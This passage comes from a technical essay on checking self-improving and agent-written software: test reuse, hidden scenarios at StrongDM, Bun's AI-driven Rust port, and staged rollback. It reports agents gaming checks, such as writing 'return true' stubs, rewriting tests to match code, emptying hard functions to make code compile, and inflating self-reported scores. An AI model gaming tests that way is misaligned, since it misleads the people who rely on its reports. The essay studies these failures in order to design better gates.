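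PACE does not stop the test set from becoming less reliable with reuse either. Its guarantee requires a useless candidate to be equally likely to win or lose each task on which the two versions' results differ. If earlier verdicts have steered the agent towards edits that suit the 40 problems, winning and losing are no longer equally likely. ZayxShawn acknowledges that the theorem does not cover this case.

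### Little overfitting on ImageNet and Kaggle

Researchers have used some test sets for years with less damage than the theory suggests. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for two image-recognition benchmarks, ImageNet and CIFAR-10, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy was 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet test set and 3 to 15 points lower on the new CIFAR-10 test set.

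The pattern of the falls does not look like the result of reuse. On ImageNet, a model's new accuracy was roughly

new = 1.11 × old − 20.2,

in percentage points. A model that scored 70% on the old set scores 57.5% on the new one, and a model that scored 80% scores 68.6%. Later models had benefited from more years of feedback on the old test set, so overfitting should have hurt them most, but they lost least. Recht and colleagues think the new images were slightly harder. The ranking of the models hardly changed, which matters more to a promotion gate than the lost points, because a gate only has to tell which of two versions is better.

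Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, studied 120 competitions on Kaggle, a website where teams compete to make the best predictions. Entrants see their scores on one part of the test set, and a second part decides the final ranking. The two scores usually matched closely, and even among the best submissions the gap was typically below one percentage point. The exceptions included a competition whose visible scores were based on 90 examples and another whose data came from seven people.

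*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) gives several possible reasons. Competing models make similar mistakes, so testing another one reveals little new. Researchers may also look only at whether they have beaten the previous best. Blum and Hardt point out that researchers who do this are in effect already using the Ladder.

The size of the test sets could also explain much of the result. One Kaggle competition scored 35,247 submissions on about 249,000 examples. If all the submissions had been equally good and their errors independent, the luckiest would have scored only about 0.4 points above its true accuracy. On a gate with 200 tasks, the luckiest of 100 candidates that all had a true pass rate of 60% would score almost 9 points above that rate. Both figures would be smaller if the candidates made similar errors, but the shop's gate is much closer in size to the competition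 with 90 examples than to the typical competition.

### Do agents overfit more than people?

The evidence on research agents is mixed. *AIRA_2* (2026) cites earlier experiments on MLE-bench, a set of Kaggle competitions for agents. The share of competitions in which agents won medals was 9 to 13 percentage points higher when each final submission was chosen by its test score instead of its validation score. *AIRA_2* attributes this gap to agents gaming the scores they report and to the use of one validation set for both the search and the final choice.

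This gap overstates the overfitting, because choosing by the test score would help even if nobody had overfitted. Any validation score contains some error, and when the winner is picked on the same data used to award medals, some submissions win medals through luck on the test. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) measured a similar gap and tried several remedies, including strict validation rules, but had too little data to tell whether they worked. It suggests that the gap may depend on how many different validation methods the agent mixes, rather than on how many submissions it makes.

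*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) is more encouraging. One Claude agent searched for a good method using a validation set, and another then had to reproduce the result from a short prompt and the training data alone. A short prompt has little room for the quirks of a particular validation set, so a gain that the second agent reproduces is probably real. The same agents did overfit when they had access to the validation data and were told to maximise the validation score above all else. In that setting, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out result at 38 of 102 checkpoints.

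A loop that keeps every score increase rewards behavior close to what that instruction calls for. The shop could use the same test before promoting a self-modified agent, by asking for a short description of the changes and having a fresh agent apply them to the original version. If most of the gain disappears, it probably depended on details of the tasks. SpecBench found that longer searches often widen the gap between visible and hidden scores, which is another reason not to rely on Kaggle's reassuring record.

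### Agents that write their own tests

All these remedies assume that someone other than the agent chooses the tests. In *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026) let agents rewrite their tests along with their code. The verifier-deployment gap is the researchers' term for the difference between an agent's score on its own tests and its performance on a hidden evaluation.

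Seven models wrote programs to play five Atari games, starting from a weak program and a few tests. In each of ten rounds, the agent could edit both. The hidden evaluation changed the game's behaviour slightly, for example by sometimes repeating the previous action. In all 35 combinations of model and game, the final program scored at least 0.70 out of 1 on the agent's own tests, yet 15 of the programs played worse than random moves. GPT-5.5's programs got a perfect 1.00 on its own tests in every game:

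| Game | Random play | GPT-5.5's program | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.7 | 7.4 | 30.5 |
| Pong | −20.7 | −21.0 | 14.6 |
| Space Invaders | 148 | 272 | 1,669 |
| Seaquest | 68 | 0 | 42,055 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 307 | 879 | 6,952 |

Six of the 15 failures were in Pong, where random play is already close to the lowest possible score of −21. Some agents never find a good strategy, while others find one and later edit it away. Losing a good strategy is more worrying for a promotion gate. In one Breakout run, DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached 17.6, dropped to 7.5, recovered to 18.1 and finished at 12.2, while almost all of its own tests passed throughout.

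Rules about the tests did not help reliably. One condition allowed only edits that made the tests stricter, but an agent can make tests stricter without making them more relevant. Another required the program to beat a trivial program. In Breakout, each condition produced lower average scores than no protection for four of six models.

Guo and colleagues' own remedy, SEAL, runs the candidate and the incumbent on a hidden audit and accepts the candidate unless it is clearly worse. If *b* is the incumbent's audit score and *c* the candidate's, the condition is

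*c* ≥ *b* − max(δ, ρ|*b*|),

where δ and ρ set the tolerance. The agent hears only "accept" or "reject", and a rejection restores both the old program and the old tests. All six models did better in Breakout with SEAL than without protection. When the agent could also see the audit scores after a rejection, the results were worse for five models and the same for one, though three runs per model leave a lot of room for chance.

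SEAL's improvement may come more from restoring old versions than from the hidden audit. In a smaller comparison with equal numbers of candidates, the average Breakout score was 7.7 without protection and 15.4 with SEAL. A gate that used the agent's own tests but also restored the old version after a rejection reached 13.9. *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026) argues that a self-improving agent should run unattended only if the system keeps the old version and somebody has measured how reliable the checks are. Keeping the old version takes much less work than measuring the checks' reliability.

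SEAL's tolerance also allows a slow decline. With a tolerance of 5%, twenty accepted changes that each lower the audit score by 5% would leave only 36% of the original score. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that passing such a gate does not prove steady improvement, and that a hidden audit used for many candidates still needs a separate argument that its results remain valid. In one of Guo and colleagues' runs, an accepted change raised the audit score from 12.7 to 14.2 while the hidden evaluation score fell from 17.6 to 13.8. The shop can prevent the slow decline by comparing each candidate with the best earlier version as well as the incumbent. To detect a misleading audit, it needs a second set of hidden tasks that never influences which changes the agent keeps.

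## StrongDM and Bun: shipping code that people have not read line by line

Guo and colleagues' agents could rewrite the tests used to evaluate them. Engineers at StrongDM, which sells software that controls access to company servers and data, met a similar problem in July 2025, when a team of three began building software without writing any code by hand. They moved the tests out of the agents' reach and stopped reading the code. In May 2026, Jarred Sumner was more cautious with Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript. His agents translated about half a million lines of code into another programming language, and the translated code had to pass a test suite that already existed when they began.

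### StrongDM's rules

McCarthy (2026), StrongDM's chief technology officer, sets out two rules in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*: people must not write code, and they must not review it. McCarthy adds that a team should spend at least $1,000 a day per engineer on model usage.

The team began with ordinary tests, and its agents soon took shortcuts such as `return true`, which gives the same answer whatever the input. A function that decides whether someone may open a database could pass this way if the tests covered only people who should have access. An agent can also rewrite a test stored beside the code to match what the code does.

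McCarthy's team therefore turned to scenarios. A scenario describes a user's whole task from start to finish, and the team often keeps it outside the codebase, like held-out data. A language model judges the result. Some of StrongDM's products contain agents themselves and behave differently from run to run, so the team also replaced pass or fail with a graded measure called satisfaction:

satisfaction = runs that probably satisfy the user / all runs observed, across all scenarios.

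To run scenarios in bulk, the team built working copies of six outside services: Okta (which manages company logins), Slack, Jira, Google Docs, Google Drive and Google Sheets. The copies have no usage limits, so the team can run thousands of scenarios an hour and test failures that would be dangerous on the live services. Willison (2026), in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*, explains that agents built the copies from each service's public documentation. They aimed for full compatibility with the popular client libraries, the ready-made code that other programs use to connect to the real service.

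### One feature through the pipeline

Willison saw simulated employees introduce themselves in the copy of Slack, shortly before they would need access to various systems. A feature for such employees might go through the pipeline like this:

1. An engineer writes the requirement. A new employee who asks in Slack gets access to her department's Drive folder, and loses it when she leaves the company.
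2. The team prepares 20 scenarios outside the codebase. In one, Maya joins the finance department, asks for the folder and opens a file. In another, she resigns and Okta deactivates her account.
3. Agents write the code without seeing the scenarios.
4. Simulated employees act out each scenario ten times against the copies of Okta, Slack and Drive.
5. A model reads the record of each run and decides whether the user would be satisfied. It approves 190 of the 200 runs, so satisfaction is 95%.
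6. The agents receive a report on the failures, revise the code and try again until the score is high enough.

Like Gray Swan's average cheating rates, an average score of 95% can hide one scenario that fails every time. If that scenario is Maya's resignation, former employees can keep reading the finance department's files. The gate therefore needs a minimum score for each scenario as well as for the average. For security scenarios, it could require 300 runs without a failure, which would show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. This takes minutes at thousands of runs an hour, but it measures the failure rate only in the simulation.

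Satisfaction is also an odd goal for access software, because the user is not always the person who gets hurt. Maya would be satisfied if she could still open the folder after resigning, so the scenario has to specify whose interests count.

### Weak points in the design

The quality of the gate depends on who writes the scenarios. StrongDM says that people define the system's purpose, scenarios and constraints. McCarthy's account includes a picture of an interface for curating "synthetic" scenarios, which suggests that models draft at least some of them. An engineer who picks from a model's drafts can throw out bad scenarios but may not notice that one is missing, such as the scenario where Maya resigns.

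McCarthy does not say what information the agents receive after a failed run. A full transcript would reveal the scenario and make it a visible test, while a percentage alone would reveal little. Even less detailed reports would gradually make the scenarios less reliable, as repeated verdicts do to any hidden test, so the team would need a second set that it runs only before a release, reporting any failures to a person.

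Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* objects that the writer and the judge are the same kind of model and may share blind spots. The copied services add a similar risk. Suppose the real Okta sometimes takes several minutes to report a deactivation, but a model concludes from the documentation that the report is immediate. If that model builds both the copy and the product, the two will agree and the scenario will pass. The client libraries help, because other people wrote them, but they are a better check on the format of messages than on their timing. The judge is easier to replace, because an ordinary program can check whether Maya can still open the folder in the copy of Drive after she resigns.

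McCarthy gives no defect counts, no record of security incidents and no comparison with reviewed code, so outsiders cannot tell how well a high satisfaction score predicts reliable software. The team published the code for one tool, about 32,000 lines, but a single tool cannot show how often the gate accepts bad changes.

Willison supports the design because hidden scenarios imitate an outside testing team, which is expensive but very effective. When he visited in October 2025, three months after the team formed, the team already had working copies of the services and a swarm of simulated testers. He has doubts about the cost of $1,000 a day per engineer, or about $20,000 a month, and he notes that security software is the last thing one would expect people to build from unreviewed code.

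The evidence supports StrongDM's hidden scenarios much more strongly than its ban on reading code. SpecBench's held-out tests caught serious faults that visible tests missed, but METR's maintainers found faults by reading code that had passed held-out tests. StrongDM could keep its scenarios hidden and still have someone read the few hundred lines that control who gets access.

### Who answers for a failure

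The Stanford Law School article also raises the question of who is liable if an access system fails because of an error that no person saw: the engineers who designed the pipeline, the company that supplied the model, or the vendor. The customer's contract is normally with the vendor, whoever or whatever wrote the code, so the vendor's disclaimers may be the more practical problem. According to the article, vendors still use the disclaimers they used when people wrote and reviewed every line, and these leave the customer little to claim.

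Disclosure is also a problem. A vendor can truthfully tell a customer that agents wrote the product and that its satisfaction score exceeded the threshold, but no industry standard defines a sufficient score. The article suggests warranties tied to satisfaction scores or scenario coverage, but no vendor offers them yet. A customer could already ask for the scores on the security scenarios and for permission to add a few secret scenarios of its own.

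### Hotfixes at a two-person factory

Other teams have since described similar pipelines. According to *Strands Factory* (Meral, 2026), the developers of Strands, a set of open-source tools for building agents, use their own factory for much of their daily work. Its agents reproduce reported bugs, write tested pull requests and review changes.

Accidentally in Code's *What validation looks like in a two-person software factory* (2026) gives some of the defect data that McCarthy leaves out. The factory merged 31 pull requests in April 2026 and 931 in November, a pace at which two people could hardly read every change closely. The team made eight hotfixes (urgent repairs to the live product) in August, seven of them for defects, and four in November, only one of them for a defect. Running the automatic checks consistently costs the team more than the AI does.

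The hotfix rate of one urgent defect in 931 changes is low, but it is itself a proxy. It omits faults that nobody has noticed and faults that can wait for an ordinary change. A team that merges 30 changes a day can also repair many defects within hours without calling the repairs hotfixes. A count of all user-reported defects, with the date of the change that caused each one, would be more informative.

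### Bun's older test suite

Bun combines a JavaScript runtime with a package manager, a test runner and other tools, and has over 22 million downloads a month. Sumner wrote the original in Zig, which requires programmers to release memory themselves, and mistakes in doing so caused leaks and crashes. Rust's compiler rejects many such mistakes. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how about 64 copies of Claude at a time translated 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust in 11 days, for around $165,000. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so the company had an interest in the project's success.

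The tests are written in TypeScript, which Bun runs, so the same suite could test both the old and new versions. On Linux, the suite has 60,624 tests containing about 1.39 million checks. They cover memory leaks, heavy network use and work with real web frameworks. In the first full run on the test servers, 972 test files had failures. Two days later, 23 did, and the Rust version eventually passed on Linux, macOS and Windows. Sumner reports that the team did not skip or delete any tests, and that he checked that the tests were running.

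This gate has a large advantage over StrongDM's. People had built up the test suite around Bun's existing behaviour, so the expected answers did not come from the agents that had to match them. Compiling was a much weaker proxy than the test suite, and the agents did look for shortcuts. When Sumner asked them to make the code compile, they replaced difficult functions with empty ones.

michaellady (2026), in *How Bun PR #30412 (claude/phase-a-port) ports Zig to Rust*, suspects that the team adjusted the tests to suit the new code, and cites three edits from the last 48 hours before the merge. By their titles, one undid earlier changes to existing tests and another switched tests back on, both of which make the gate stricter. The third changed tests that expect an error on very deeply nested files. Sumner has a reasonable explanation for it: the Rust version needs less memory per level, so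 it could read a file that used to make Bun give up.

### What review took place

At least two other agents reviewed each agent's code, in separate sessions and with instructions to look only for faults. Sumner spent three hours working out translation rules with Claude, tried them on three files first, and monitored the work for most of the 11 days. He checked whether the reviewers were catching differences between the two versions and read a lot of the code side by side.

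Sumner cannot have closely read all of the about one million lines that the change added, because he would have had to read 3,800 lines an hour, day and night. According to michaellady, GitHub shows no approving review by another person. Sumner mostly reviewed the process, and when he found a fault, he changed the agents' instructions instead of correcting the code by hand.

Kelley (2026), the creator of Zig, asks in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* why anyone should trust a test suite that had missed so many bugs in the Zig version. His objection is a good one. By July, the Rust version had fixed 128 bugs that were still present in the last Zig release, and the suite had missed all of them. But a translation only needs to be no worse than the original, which is a lower standard than new software has to meet. Rust's compiler also checks for many of the memory errors that the tests had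 missed. Kelley's argument is stronger against anyone who takes a perfect test score as proof that the new version has no new bugs.

### Faults that appeared later

In July, Sumner listed 19 known regressions, all already fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. Zig's `assert` always runs the code inside it, but release builds omit Rust's `debug_assert!` and everything inside it. The agents had translated `assert` to `debug_assert!` where the code inside was necessary, so a feature that reloads web pages after an edit worked in debug builds but broke in some projects in release builds. A reviewer comparing the two files would see nearly identical lines.

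In another case, an agent left a placeholder value of 64 where the original had 2,048. This lowered the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000. Some real projects exceeded the new limit, but evidently nothing in the test suite did.

Some faults were harder to see. michaellady describes an audit during the port that found 23 places where the compiler had produced faulty machine code because the Rust source broke a rule about shared memory that the compiler relies on. Another review, just after the merge, led to fixes for 36 security findings. The team dropped three proposed fixes, one of which would have introduced a new memory error. michaellady relied on research agents for the analysis and had to withdraw an earlier claim, so the details deserve some caution. *2026 W20* (kt3k, 2026) independently lists fixes for the same kinds of memory fault in the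 week of the merge. Sumner reports 11 rounds of security review since then.

After the merge on 14 May, Sumner first offered the code as a "canary", an early version for volunteers, so most users did not receive it right away. Anthropic's Claude Code began using it on 17 June, and Willison confirmed its use by finding 563 Rust file names in his installed copy of Claude Code. Prisma, which runs a hosting service, found that the Rust version behaved better than the stable one under its conditions, but warned that the translated code still needed review.

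In *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, Piirainen complains of repeatedly missed release dates and counts more than 5,000 open pull requests. *Bun 1.4* (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026) announced the first stable Rust version on 20 August, 98 days after the merge. The team added many features in that time, but the delay suggests that writing the code took less time than getting it ready for release.

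Even after those 98 days, the next release fixed at least 15 faults labelled as regressions in 1.4.0, according to *Bun v1.4.1* (Sumner, 2026). For example, web requests with a time limit of four seconds or less timed out too early, and one way of deleting a folder stopped working. Sumner does not separate faults in the translation from faults in the new features. Version 1.4.2 then fixed two regressions that 1.4.1 had introduced.

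The team later ported a TypeScript type checker and used a stronger gate for it. The port passed all 51,210 of the original tool's conformance checks, but Sumner (2026), in *Bun v1.4.3*, considers such tests insufficient for a program this complex. The team also deliberately misconfigured 72 open-source projects and ran the old and new tools on each. Every error had to match in file, line, column and error code. This is probably the best gate available for a translation, although it would also preserve the old program's bugs.

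In *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Gergely says that repeating the rewrite requires a motivated engineer who knows the code very well, an extremely robust test suite, and a willingness to spend a lot on models. Few projects have a test suite that robust.

### How often nobody reviews the change

Agents' pull requests are often merged without a recorded review. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* (2026) examined 230 merged pull requests by agents from 7 May to 5 June 2026, all in public repositories that belonged to organisations or had at least ten stars. Of these, 44.3% had no human reviewer.

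| Agent | Merged without a human reviewer | Median time to merge | Changes that touched tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | 12.5% | 4.3 hours | 35.8% |
| GitHub Copilot | 21.7% | 43 minutes | 28.3% |
| Devin | 58.3% | 17 minutes | 19.2% |
| OpenAI Codex | 61.3% | 11 minutes | 40.8% |
| Jules | 62.5% | 1.2 hours | 17.5% |
| Claude Code | 66.7% | 25 minutes | 42.5% |

The sample averages only 38 pull requests per agent, so small differences in the first column mean little. Amplifying counts only reviewers other than the author. A developer who asks Claude Code for a change, reads it carefully and merges it under her own name does not count as a reviewer, and Sumner's reading of Bun would not count either. The share of changes that nobody read is therefore probably below 44.3%, although a recorded review may have been only a quick glance.

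The last column is more worrying for a promotion gate. For every agent, most changes did not add or edit tests. An existing suite can show that a change has not broken old features, but it rarely tests a new one.

### Staged release and automatic rollback

A company can also test a change on its real users through a staged release, in which perhaps 1% of customers get the new version while the rest keep the old one. The company compares the two groups' error rates and response times, then expands the release to 10%, 50% and finally everyone. With automatic rollback, a program restores the old version as soon as a measure crosses a set limit. The agent cannot memorise this test, because it consists of what customers do with the new version after its release.

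Suppose the online shop handles 100,000 orders a day, 0.5% of which normally fail, and a new version doubles the failure rate. With 1% of customers on the new version, the shop expects ten failures a day instead of five. A rule that rolls back at ten failures would catch the fault on the first day only 54% of the time, and would reject a harmless version 3% of the time. At the 10% stage, the shop expects 100 failures a day instead of 50, and a limit of 70 would catch nearly every such fault with very few false alarms. Moving on after one day at 1% with fewer than ten failures is reasonable only if the 10% stage lasts long enough to catch the faults that the 1% stage missed.

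Rare faults are much harder to catch. If a fault ruins one order in 100,000, a day at the 1% stage has about a 1% chance of including a case. The shop would need around 300,000 orders on the new version, or 300 days at that stage, for a 95% chance of seeing one. A release carried out in June also wouldn't reveal a discount code that fails only on the night the clocks move forward.

The early users may also differ from everyone else. Claude Code put the Rust version of Bun on a very large number of machines, and Sumner reports that "barely anyone noticed". But Claude Code is one program and uses only some of Bun's features, so its smooth release is little evidence of how well the package manager works or how Bun handles unusually large projects.

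Some harm can appear after the comparison has ended. A small memory leak may take weeks to crash a server, and the duplicated time-zone rule in the shop's code did no damage until somebody changed the original.

Some faults improve the measurements. If expired discount codes keep working, no order fails and sales probably rise, so a rollback rule based on errors and sales would keep the faulty version. To catch this fault, the shop has to count discounts granted after the codes expire. The fault that lets Maya keep her access is just as hard to notice, because she has no reason to complain and the software reports no error. StrongDM's customers could check for it with a test account that they deactivate every day and then try to use.

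Rollback also restores only the software. It cannot recall an email, retrieve a file that a stranger has copied, or bring back deleted records without a backup. A change that could send emails, expose files, or delete records needs stricter checks before it reaches its first real user. Delaying permanent deletion would leave time for the measurements to show a problem.
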